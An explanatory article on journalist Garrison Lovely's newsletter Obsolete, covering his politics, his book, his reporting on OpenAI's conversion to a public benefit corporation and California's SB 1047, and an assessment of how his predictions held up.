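# Garrison Lovely's Obsolete newsletter and its reporting on OpenAI and California's AI bills

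## What is Obsolete, and who writes it?

Obsolete is a free Substack newsletter by Garrison Lovely, an American freelance journalist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of money and power. The site has a section devoted to the restructuring of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI used to be a business controlled by a nonprofit, with a cap on what investors could earn. In December 2024 it proposed to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests, and it completed the change in October 2025. Lovely also covered California's attempts to pass an AI safety law, both in the newsletter and in magazines.

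### The newsletter

Obsolete grew out of Lovely's personal Substack, which existed by June 2024. His biography accompanying a podcast interview that month, Clearer Thinking's *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024), directed listeners to the Substack without naming it. That December, the blogger Scott Alexander told his readers about Lovely's "new Substack", as recorded in *Garrison Lovely*, an index of Alexander's mentions of him. The name Obsolete comes from the book Lovely was writing. It is unclear exactly when he renamed the Substack, but he was using the name by April 2025.

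Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists *Obsolete* as weekly and had counted 71 issues by the first half of 2026. Lovely posts less often than that. He published nothing between mid-December 2025 and 9 April 2026, while he finished the book, and then posted ten times by the end of September. He calls his schedule "irregularly scheduled programming". Most posts get fewer than thirty likes, but three of those filed as reporting or analysis did much better: an October 2024 report on the resignation of Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for advanced AI (81 likes), a July 2025 report on a copyright lawsuit against the AI company Anthropic (52), and a June 2026 attack on the AI sceptic Ed Zitron (more than 130). These counts are modest, but he also has readers elsewhere. He reposts full articles on forums where AI safety researchers gather, and Alexander's much larger blog has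 cited his work several times.

The site separates "Original Reporting" from "Analysis" and has a third section for Lovely's writing in other publications. In April 2026, Lovely had eleven pieces under original reporting, nine of them from February to July 2025. Of the ten posts from April to September 2026, he files six under analysis, and the other four announce the book, excerpt it or point to an article in TIME.

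Obsolete applies its section labels loosely. One piece under original reporting is, according to its subtitle, a close reading of what technology executives say in public. The October 2025 news article on regulators' agreement to OpenAI's restructuring appears under analysis, as does a July 2026 call to stop the AI industry's central project altogether. There is no heading for opinion, so readers have to read a post to find out whether it is reporting or advocacy.

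### Lovely's career and his argument

Before covering AI, Lovely wrote about McKinsey, the consulting firm where he once worked. His "Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower" was a cover story in The Nation, a left-wing American magazine. According to OR Books' page for *Obsolete*, he has since written for the New York Times, Nature, the BBC, Bloomberg, TIME, The Verge and others, and was a Reporter in Residence at the Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic investment firm.

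In the Clearer Thinking interview, he traced his politics to the same period, when Donald Trump's election and "serving some unsavory clients" at McKinsey pushed him towards both socialism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. He thinks both treat people in distant countries as the moral equals of those at home. He sees effective altruism as a way to find how best to improve the world as it is, and socialism as an explanation of why some people have so much of the money and power in the first place. His programme is milder than the word "socialism" may suggest: public health insurance, workers on company boards, state ownership of natural monopolies, and some humility about changing everything at once.

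Lovely became a writer on AI with "Can Humanity Survive AI?", the January 2024 cover story of the socialist magazine Jacobin. It described a three-sided debate. AI safety people think machines of human-level ability may come soon and could cause human extinction. Boosters agree such machines are near and want them sooner. The AI ethics community doubts they are near and wants attention on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Lovely took the extinction risk seriously but attributed it to an economic cause. In an extract he posted as *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, he responded to the common suggestion that people could simply unplug a dangerous system. He argued that by the time a model can threaten humanity, it will probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier.

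From this he drew a thesis that runs through the newsletter. *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, published in Obsolete in August 2024, argues that the ethics and safety camps should see that they share a much stronger opponent in the technology industry. He supported this by comparing spending. AI safety start-ups and nonprofits received about $144 million in 2022, while industry spent roughly $94 million on AI lobbying in the United States in the first quarter of 2023 alone and €113 million that year on lobbying the European Union. The comparison is rough because American disclosure forms do not split a firm's lobbying spending by subject, so a figure for "AI lobbying" can include a good deal of lobbying on other subjects. But the gap is wide enough that some correction would not close it, and the industry figures exclude the hundreds of billions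 invested in AI itself.

Some in the ethics camp had a rival explanation, that the industry itself spreads talk of extinction to crowd out regulation of present harms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Lovely that the talk was a play "to take all the air out of the room". Lovely responded by pointing to SB 1047, the California bill on safeguards and liability for the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. AI safety groups helped write the bill, and nearly every firm in the industry fought it. That would be odd if companies had been using talk of extinction to get rules they liked.

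That answers the charge of conspiracy better than it answers the worry about crowding out, which could happen without a conspiracy. On crowding out, Lovely cited research in a 2026 interview, Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, in which people who read arguments about extinction grew more worried about it and no less worried about existing harms. He also gave the counterargument that a legislature has limited time and political capital even if the public's capacity for worry can grow, which the research doesn't address. In August 2024 he had only a partial answer to whether one kind of bill displaces the other, which was that many opponents of SB 1047 spoke well of other bills aimed at immediate harms.

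### From pausing to stopping

Lovely spent almost three years on his book, *Obsolete*. In 2025, the bookseller Tomlinsons listed it with the subtitle "Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence" and a publication date of that October. OR Books and The Nation published it in September 2026 with a new subtitle, which ends "Race to Replace Us—and How to Stop It".

The book mainly reframes the industry's goal. Companies speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which suggests a mind. Lovely prefers to think of a machine that produces labour, and he calls the effort to build it the "Obsoleting Project". When he announced the book in Obsolete in April 2026, he also described what he calls the Alignment Polycrisis. Researchers usually treat alignment as the technical problem of getting a machine to do what its makers want, and sometimes add the moral problem of wanting the right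 things. Lovely adds an economic problem, since competing firms will do only as much alignment as helps them compete, and a geopolitical one, since fear of foreign rivals speeds up the race. On this view a technical solution would not be enough, because a perfectly obedient machine that replaces labour would still let its owners do without everyone else.

For most of the time he was writing, Lovely's main recommendation was to "build a pause button", that is, to prepare the technical and political means to halt AI development if it became too dangerous. He came to think that he had chosen the idea because nobody could object to it. His change of position is clearest in Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, of 28 July 2026. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had just signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately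 pace" the automation of AI development. Lovely welcomed the letter but said it fell short. He argued that if the project itself is objectionable, the sensible response is to stop it, and that the main obstacle is the industry's success in persuading Washington that nobody can.

Lovely asserts more than he shows in this short post. He calls stopping "nearly universally appealing" without citing a poll, and refers readers to the book for the full case. The book's main precedent is the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with turning Ronald Reagan towards arms control. That is stronger evidence that a mass movement can sway a hostile president than that one could hold back a technology which many firms in several countries are building for profit.

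By November 2026 the newsletter's menu had a new item, "Organize Against the Machine", ahead of the reporting. Most of the articles on OpenAI and California predate this turn to campaigning, but Lovely was not a neutral reporter before then. His January 2024 Jacobin story ended with the line "it's capitalism versus humanity", and he held the pause-button view for much of the time he was reporting on OpenAI.

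### Criticism of his standpoint

Little criticism of Lovely has been published, and much of it comes from people who like his work. The most useful critic is Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and is close to effective altruism but not a socialist. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, written in October 2024 after the veto, he quoted the Jacobin story as a sign that socialists were warming to the AI safety movement. He added in a footnote that Lovely was "himself an effective altruist, one of our few really committed socialists", so his article could not show much about what other socialists thought. Alexander considered Jacobin's decision to print the piece still some evidence of that shift. He also said that he had clashed with Lovely over socialism and was grateful to have him as an ally. Two months later he called Lovely's articles some of the better coverage of SB 1047.

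Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, warns AI safety advocates in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* against joining forces with unions and technology-ethics activists, though he does not name Lovely. He thinks such partners dislike AI in general and care little about catastrophe, and that the movement would become "just another generic left-wing cause" and lose its natural friends among people who favour technology. Alexander answered that coalition partners do not need to agree on everything, and that supporters had already weakened the bill for opponents who gave nothing back.

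Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, raised a more general doubt with Lovely. He said that regulation often makes things worse, so seeing a problem is not the same as having a better solution. Lovely replied that the choice isn't simply between more and less regulation, and that each case needs its own answer. That is sensible, but it also means that his socialism isn't enough to determine whether any particular AI bill was good.

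His ties to effective altruism matter because people in that movement fund, staff and advise much of the campaign for AI safety rules. Lovely is open about them. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, he asked the movement's online forum for help with the book, invited readers to criticise it in public and warned that it was "not orthodox AI safety". The newsletter offers some evidence of independence from the movement. Two of its harsher reports in 2025 were about Anthropic, the AI company with the closest links to effective altruism. One covered what Lovely called the company's quiet retreat from its safety commitments, and the other covered a copyright suit that could have ruined it.

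It is fairer to criticize Lovely's sourcing. His interviewees for the book include Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, and Helen Toner, who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed its chief executive. They also include Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI's present harms, so they are not all from one side. But in the August 2024 Obsolete post, Lovely, who noted that he is no lawyer, relied on Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher who badly wanted the bill to pass, to judge whether late amendments had gutted it. Cohen may well have been right, but a lawyer with no stake in the outcome would have been a better source.

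There is less evidence about Lovely's financial interests. The newsletter is free, the Omidyar residency is over, and none of these critics has made an issue of either. His book is a clearer commercial interest. The July 2026 post opens by asking readers to pre-order it on Amazon, and several other posts that year were written to promote it.

Reviews of the book have been few and mostly kind. Publishers Weekly called it a "disquieting debut", and Lovely's site for *Obsolete* quotes praise from Vox and from Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind that state's AI safety bill. Authors choose the praise on their own sites, and some of the warmest praise comes from people with ties to Lovely or the book. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who endorses the book on the OR Books page, was also interviewed for it. Jacobin publishes Lovely's work, and its September review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*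 (2026), grants that his claim about a tiny group trying to make everyone obsolete may sound "tendentious at best", but agrees that the companies have been candid about wanting to do away with human labour. Friendship is a less likely explanation for support from the right, such as that of Greg Conti, a Princeton political theorist and an editor at large of Compact magazine, who has recommended the book to sceptics.

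Two objections concern the substance of the book. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, casts Lovely as one of the "prophets" in a misleading contest of humans against machines. It argues that people already use AI widely and will decide what it becomes. The essay came out before the book, and it fits the book's subtitle better than its argument, since Lovely calls deep learning "incredible" and wants to redirect it. Patrick McKenzie, who hosts Complex Systems, doubted the book's central image. He said the machine produces cognition, and he was not ready to call that labour itself. If he is right, AI could grow very powerful and still leave people plenty of work.

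### OpenAI before December 2024

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It was legally a charity, so it had no owners and had to use its assets for its stated purpose of developing AI for the public's benefit, not for anyone's private gain.

Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI's work turned out to need, so in 2019 it set up an unusual for-profit arm beneath the nonprofit. Profits were capped, and the earliest investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could take out no more than $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became fantastically profitable, which was the situation its founders had in mind. The nonprofit's board also governed the business and was legally bound to put the mission ahead of the investors. Microsoft invested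 $1 billion in 2019 and many billions more later.

The board used its power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Altman was back in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The nonprofit had formal control, but employees and investors could threaten serious damage to the company if the board used it. Investors soon wanted to end the formal control too. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not convert within two years.

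OpenAI could not end its old structure by a vote alone. A charity has no shareholders to sue when its directors misuse its property, and the public it is meant to serve is too diffuse to go to court, so in the United States that job falls to the state attorney general, a state's chief legal officer. OpenAI had to deal with the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters and assets. They can demand documents, negotiate conditions and sue to block a transaction. In a large precedent from the 1990s, state regulators made Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that became a for-profit company, hand over assets worth about $3 billion to two new charitable foundations. Control of a business is also a charitable asset, and a charity that gives it up for too little has given away something it held for the public.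 OpenAI therefore had to put a price on control of a company that investors had just valued at $157 billion.

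## What did Obsolete report about OpenAI's restructuring?

Lovely's first post on the restructuring was about the price of control over OpenAI. His index page, *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring*, lists seven posts from 10 February to 28 October 2025. For three of them he obtained documents, one of which became public the same day. He based the others on interviews, court papers, company announcements and other journalists' work.

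### Musk's bid

On 10 February 2025, investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal broke the news, and Lovely's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* explained why Musk would make an offer that OpenAI was bound to refuse. OpenAI had to pay the nonprofit a fair price for control, and a rival's offer set a minimum for that price.

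Press reports had put the nonprofit's compensation at $37.5 billion in October 2024, a quarter of the new company, and at about $30 billion in January. Musk's group was offering $97.4 billion, roughly three times as much, and promised to match any higher bid. If the board settled for $30 billion, it would have to explain why it had turned down Musk's offer.

Lovely also made his own estimate of what control of OpenAI was worth. Buyers typically pay 20 to 30% more for control of a company than the shares alone would cost, and sometimes as much as 70%. He applied those percentages to the $300 billion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking, which put the value of control between $60 billion and $210 billion. That range is too wide to be very useful, and the percentages come from ordinary takeovers, while control of OpenAI is a very unusual asset. Michael Dorff, who runs a business law institute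 at UCLA, had already told him that AGI could be worth "almost infinite amounts of money", which would make any price a matter for litigation.

His reading of Musk's motive was common. Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's centre on nonprofit law, said in *Emergency pod*, an interview about the bid, that most people saw it as a tactic to bring OpenAI up to about $100 billion. But a minimum price matters only if there is a sale. OpenAI's lawyers later called the bid a sham and argued that it was irrelevant once the nonprofit had decided to keep control.

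The effect of Musk's bid is hard to see in the final numbers. The nonprofit ended up with 26% of the new company, almost exactly the share reported four months before he made his offer. The stake was worth far more in dollars because OpenAI's valuation had risen. The nonprofit also kept some control, so it gave up less for that share than it would have under the original plan, but by then the bid was only one of several pressures on OpenAI.

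### The former employees and the first letter

In February, experts told Lovely that the key question was whether the nonprofit got a fair price. By April, after a post on a March ruling in Musk's lawsuit, he was talking to people who considered that the wrong question. A former OpenAI employee asked him to imagine that a charity devoted to the safe use of nuclear technology controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943, and to say how much money it should accept for that control. Dorff agreed that no amount would help the nonprofit pursue its mission better, and Chan Loui said OpenAI was changing its purpose, which would require a court's permission.

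These interviews were the main new material in Lovely's 17 April post, which also covered a public court brief that twelve former employees had filed in support of Musk's case. The former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, argued that OpenAI had recruited them with a promise of nonprofit control. One of them, Todor Markov, said in a sworn declaration that OpenAI had used its Charter, the 2018 statement of its principles, as "a smokescreen" to attract idealistic staff, while the Charter provided "no real check" on the company's growth.

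Markov's claim is harder to prove than the brief's because it is about what OpenAI's leaders intended all along. If the Charter never restrained anyone, opponents of the restructuring also have to explain what the public would lose. Their best answer is probably that the attorneys general could enforce the old duties even if management ignored them. In May, OpenAI's lawyers cited the brief in their own favor, quoting its description of the nonprofit structure as a "fundamental safeguard" to show that the 2019 arrangement had been a good one.

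For this post, Lovely searched securities filings, news reports and a business database. He found that at least seven of the ten directors OpenAI listed as independent, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. These directors were supposed to bargain on the public's behalf with a business whose success could make them richer. That doesn't show that any of them voted for the wrong reasons, and the chair, Bret Taylor, had promised to recuse himself where he had a conflict.

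The first Not For Private Gain letter came six days later. Lovely's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* described a 25-page document with more than thirty signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. Lovely had obtained a copy, but his story was not exclusive, since Jones (2025) covered the letter for Semafor the same morning in *Law experts, former employees push to stop OpenAI's nonprofit structure change*.

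Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring whatever price OpenAI offered. The signatories argued that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it, and that a charity with that mission could do nothing better than govern the company closest to building AGI. OpenAI had said that its structure made it harder to raise money and hire. The signatories replied that its founders had deliberately accepted such disadvantages.

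Lovely was sympathetic to the letter and mostly relayed its arguments. He quoted, without correcting it, the statement that the new company would have "legal duties to prioritize shareholder returns". Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have to balance those returns against other interests, as the campaign itself said a few weeks later. He questioned the claim that no price could be enough. He suggested that a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion might do more for the mission by lobbying for binding safety rules on every AI company than by controlling one of them, though he admitted that this sounded far-fetched.

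He also disclosed that Encode AI, an organisation behind the letter, got money from the Omidyar Network, where he was then in residence. He had once consulted for Longview Philanthropy, which had recently employed the letter's lead author, Page Hedley. OpenAI did not answer his request for comment, but it told Fortune that the nonprofit "will be strengthened" and that any changes would serve the broader public.

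### OpenAI's letter to the attorney general

On 5 May, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all. Twelve days later Lovely published his best scoop of the series, a 13-page letter that OpenAI's lawyers had sent to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 15 May. The letter answered *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), which a coalition of more than fifty California nonprofits had issued in April. Lovely got the letter from Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders. Aguilar had an obvious interest in publicity, but the letter is now public as *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), so readers can check Lovely's article, *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, against it.

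OpenAI's lawyers conceded or confirmed that:

- many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changes to the structure;
- directors of the new PBC would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects;
- the nonprofit would swap its existing economic interests for shares and have "access to" the PBC's technology;
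- the nonprofit could appoint the PBC's directors and remove them at any time, which earlier reporting had left open.

They denied that:

- the nonprofit was selling or converting anything, which in their view ruled out comparisons with the nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s;
- OpenAI had diverted charitable assets to private benefit;
- Microsoft had ever controlled OpenAI;
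- employees had backed Altman in November 2023 purely for the money.

They mainly attacked Musk, whom they accused of "harassment and misinformation". They also wrote that the coalition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall".

Lovely gave most prominence to the first concession, and he got it slightly wrong. He wrote that investors had declined because of OpenAI's "unusual governance structure", which by October he was calling its "nonprofit governance structure". The lawyers had said the reason was that OpenAI could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". That complaint is about the terms of what investors would own, including the profit cap, rather than who was in charge. Investors may well have disliked nonprofit control too, but the lawyers didn't tell Bonta so. Their statement was also consistent with Bloomberg's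 report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, though Lovely thought the two conflicted, because a deal can attract more money than it needs even if many investors turn it down.

Obsolete's headline, that OpenAI had "admitted" its nonprofit board was about to have a lot less power, was also too strong. The lawyers had insisted that the board would stay in control, and the loss of power was Lovely's inference. It was a good inference, though, and the most important thing in the post. The old company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. PBC directors have to balance the two, and the nonprofit can't change that by firing them, because their replacements would have the same duty. Not For Private Gain (2025) had made this argument in a follow-up letter days earlier, and added that only large shareholders can sue to enforce a Delaware PBC's public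 purpose, though there was no reported case of anyone doing so.

Lovely was less convincing on technology. He inferred from the words "access to" that the nonprofit would no longer own OpenAI's technology and would only license it, much like a commercial partner. But OpenAI also told Bonta that the nonprofit had transferred assets to the business in 2019 and that its charitable assets now consisted mainly of equity. If so, the nonprofit had probably not owned most of the technology directly for years. It stood to lose direct management of the company that owned the technology, and the ownership of AGI that OpenAI had earlier promised it.

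Lovely found someone who had signed the 2023 employee letter supporting Altman and who called OpenAI's denial "a blatant lie". Staff were in the middle of a tender offer, a chance to sell their shares to investors, and people had millions of dollars at stake. This is first-hand evidence, but from only one anonymous person. The same person said that many colleagues distrusted Altman but signed because they thought the company would otherwise collapse, so the account doesn't quite show that staff signed just for the money.

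Aguilar told Lovely that OpenAI was "implying that we are working with Musk". OpenAI's lawyers had not said that, but they mentioned Musk nearly twenty times in reply to a petition he didn't write. Meanwhile, OpenAI's representatives were emailing coalition members about a partnership based on trust. Lovely called this two-faced, which seems fair.

### Would investors fight a cap they never expected to reach?

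The letter also bears on an argument Lovely made in *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, which he published on the day of OpenAI's announcement. He had no new documents for that post and relied on a letter to staff in which Altman indicated that OpenAI would remove the profit caps.

The figures in this example are invented. An investor puts in $1 billion under a 100-times cap, so they can take out at most $100 billion. If the stake would be worth $500 billion without the cap, the investor gets $100 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $400 billion. If the stake is worth only $60 billion, the investor keeps all of it and the nonprofit gets nothing from the cap. In general, for an investment $I$ and an uncapped value $V$, the nonprofit receives $\max(0, V - 100I)$.

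Altman said the capped structure had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", which he described as simpler. Lovely replied that this made little sense, because if competition had put trillion-dollar profits out of reach, the caps would never take effect and investors would have no reason to object to them. Investors reportedly did object, so he concluded that they must have seen an appreciable chance of hitting the caps.

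He is right that the caps can't have been irrelevant, but an investor could be almost certain of never reaching a cap and still fight hard to remove it. Suppose the $500 billion outcome in the illustration has a one in a thousand chance of happening. On a $1 billion investment, the cap would then cost the investor $400 million in expected value, before discounting.

How close investors were to their profit caps also depends on when they invested. Someone who bought in at a $300 billion valuation would get a 100-fold return only if OpenAI became worth $30 trillion, even ignoring dilution. When Lovely returned to the subject in October, no company had yet been worth $5 trillion. Later investors may have had much lower caps, but OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell how close anyone was to reaching one.

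Altman's appeal to simplicity also has some independent support. Zvi Mowshowitz, a fierce critic of the restructuring, agreed in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* that the old structure was "bizarre and complex" and had made OpenAI "far less investable". He thought normal shares could be a fair compromise if OpenAI handled the change fairly. But when a co-host called the cap on investors' returns complicated in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose*, the Chicago economist Luigi Zingales replied that it was very simple and allowed an "almost infinite return".

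Lovely twice quoted Zingales's view that a 100-times cap didn't really limit OpenAI's ability to raise money. That seems to conflict with Lovely's own claim that investors were balking at the caps. Both could be true if investors disliked the caps but invested anyway, and OpenAI did raise more than $46 billion in the six months to April 2025.

Simplification may well have been a real motive for replacing capped interests with ordinary shares, but it doesn't explain how many of those shares the nonprofit should get. OpenAI could have simplified its structure and still paid the nonprofit in full for its claim on profits above the caps. Lovely's argument is strongest here, because Altman's explanation also made that claim look less valuable.

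### The terms of October 2025

On 28 October, the attorneys general announced that they would not object to the restructuring. Lovely reported the terms the same day in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* and published the new PBC's charter, which he had obtained. He called the deal a relative win on governance and an enormous loss on the profit caps.

The official terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit alone appoints the public benefit corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, they still balance the mission against those financial interests and other considerations.

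The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee must approve the PBC's actions in this area. It can order precautions and even halt the release of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of any major change to the nonprofit's rights.

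The nonprofit got better access to technology than Lovely had feared in May, on terms few commercial partners get. California's attorney general required the PBC to provide research, models and staff free of charge where the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. If the nonprofit and the PBC disagree, the nonprofit's board makes the final decision.

Lovely made one mistake about control when he wrote that the nonprofit would have "sole authority to appoint and remove" directors. Only the power to appoint is exclusive. A charter clause in the document he had just published also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out this clause in November.

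He did see the larger weakness, which Hedley had pointed out to him. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be deciding whether to fire themselves. The attorneys general asked for one more nonprofit-only director within a year. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI had not named one by September 2026. The committee has at least made some use of its powers. Kolter testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback.

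OpenAI announced that its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares. Not For Private Gain said it could not judge the deal properly without that number, and worried that the share-price target would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed over caution.

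Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The nonprofit's direct stake under the old structure was reportedly about 2%, so 26% is a much better deal if few investors reach their caps. Lovely focused on a future in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion, a figure based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI might be worth. Under the old caps, the overwhelming majority of that would have gone to the nonprofit, while a 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before dilution and the warrant. He should have mentioned more ordinary outcomes too, but the caps existed for cases like the one he chose.

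Lovely concluded that the decision had been political. His legal experts thought that OpenAI had to show the restructuring would advance its mission, but the attorneys general are elected, and the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's executives were discussing a move out of California. The memorandum contains some support for his conclusion that he didn't use. It opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and its first condition keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California. On the other hand, the Delaware Department of Justice spent a year on its review and hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, which looks like more than political cover. However, the attorneys general didn't explain in either document why the restructuring would serve the mission better than keeping the old structure.

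## How well have its judgments about OpenAI held up?

Lovely has been better at predicting OpenAI's finances than at reading the law. He made four predictions on 5 May 2025, the day OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control. On 28 October, in the post that reported the final terms, he marked two true, one false and one undecided. He graded the false one too harshly, and later evidence mostly goes against the undecided one.

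### The four predictions

| Prediction of 5 May 2025 | Lovely's grade, October 2025 | Evidence to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares with uncapped profits will replace the profit caps | True | True |
| OpenAI won't have to repay investors $26.6 billion, because they accept the plan in return for losing the caps | True | True about repayment, unproven about the reason |
| The nonprofit will get tens of billions for the removal of the caps | False | Roughly right |
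| The nonprofit will spend the money largely on OpenAI services for groups that could make life difficult for the company | Undecided | Wrong so far |

Lovely's prediction about the caps was almost certain to be right when he made it, since Altman had written that day that everyone would get ordinary stock. His prediction about repayment was riskier. As Lovely noted in May, investors in the last two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim their money if OpenAI did not end nonprofit control by certain deadlines, and OpenAI had just promised to keep that control. In October he pointed out that SoftBank, the largest of these investors, had approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment. That is good evidence that SoftBank didn't want a refund, but it doesn't show why, since investors also got simpler shares and an easier route to a stock-market listing.

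Lovely marked the compensation prediction false because the nonprofit got $130 billion, but said it got that much only because OpenAI's valuation had "skyrocketed". A reader objected that the prediction was still right at May's valuation, calculating that the stake would have been worth about $42 billion at OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion. That valuation was out of date by May, but the objection still holds with the newer figure. The 26% stake was worth $130 billion at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, and would have been worth $78 billion at the spring 2025 valuation of $300 billion.

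Lovely had not tried to predict OpenAI's growth, so "false" is too harsh. But the prediction was very loose, since at a $300 billion valuation, "tens of billions" covers any stake from about 7% to 33%. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the 26% stake compensated the nonprofit for the caps, because it also gave up direct management of the business in the same deal.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has spent

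The nonprofit has spent very little for its size. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with interests in OpenAI worth $167 billion, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of the value of those interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that $26.8 billion of the total was rights to shares, presumably the warrant.

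Most of the 2025 money went through the People-First AI Fund, a programme for community organisations. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 groups in December 2025. Another $9.5 million went to organisations such as Dollar For, which helps poor patients get hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure, which looks for new uses for existing drugs. In October 2026, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. It called the fund "product-agnostic" and said grantees could choose any AI tool or none.

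This is not what Lovely predicted. If the Foundation were buying OpenAI services for other nonprofits, it would be giving out ChatGPT subscriptions or tying its grants to the company's products. The community fund is also a small part of the Foundation's plans. In March 2026 OpenAI said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including in disease research, the economic effects of AI and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for AI's risks. In a later recruitment notice, the Foundation said it was well on its way to that goal but did not say how much it had invested so far.

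Lovely's suspicion about who would get the money has a little more support. OpenAI announced the community fund in September 2025, while the attorneys general were still reviewing the restructuring and a coalition of California nonprofits was trying to stop it. Grants to local charities, arts groups and newsrooms win OpenAI goodwill where it needs it. But a sincere community fund would make the same kinds of grants, and the 2026 grants are spread over too many states to look like a campaign aimed at California.

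OpenAI could benefit less directly. Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that the Foundation might favour programmes that teach people to use ChatGPT. The closest case so far is a grant to the Lenfest Institute to train local journalists in using AI tools, though the Foundation's description does not mention ChatGPT. There is also no public record of which AI products the recipients of unrestricted grants buy. Lovely has not been right so far, but he could still turn out to be, because nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is unspent.

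### The ruling against Musk

Lovely made a bolder claim in March 2025, after Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Elon Musk a preliminary injunction that would have frozen OpenAI's restructuring until trial. Most headlines called the ruling a defeat for Musk. Lovely argued in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision in the Musk vs. OpenAI Lawsuit* that the judge had stopped "just short" of granting the injunction and that her ruling might become the biggest obstacle to OpenAI's plans.

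Lovely wrote that the case depended on whether Musk had standing, meaning the right to sue. He said the judge found Musk's standing uncertain but would have considered an injunction justified if he clearly had it. The attorneys general have standing by statute, so Lovely thought the judge had practically invited them to act. A former OpenAI employee told him that Musk's chances of winning were "definitely over 75%" if he had standing.

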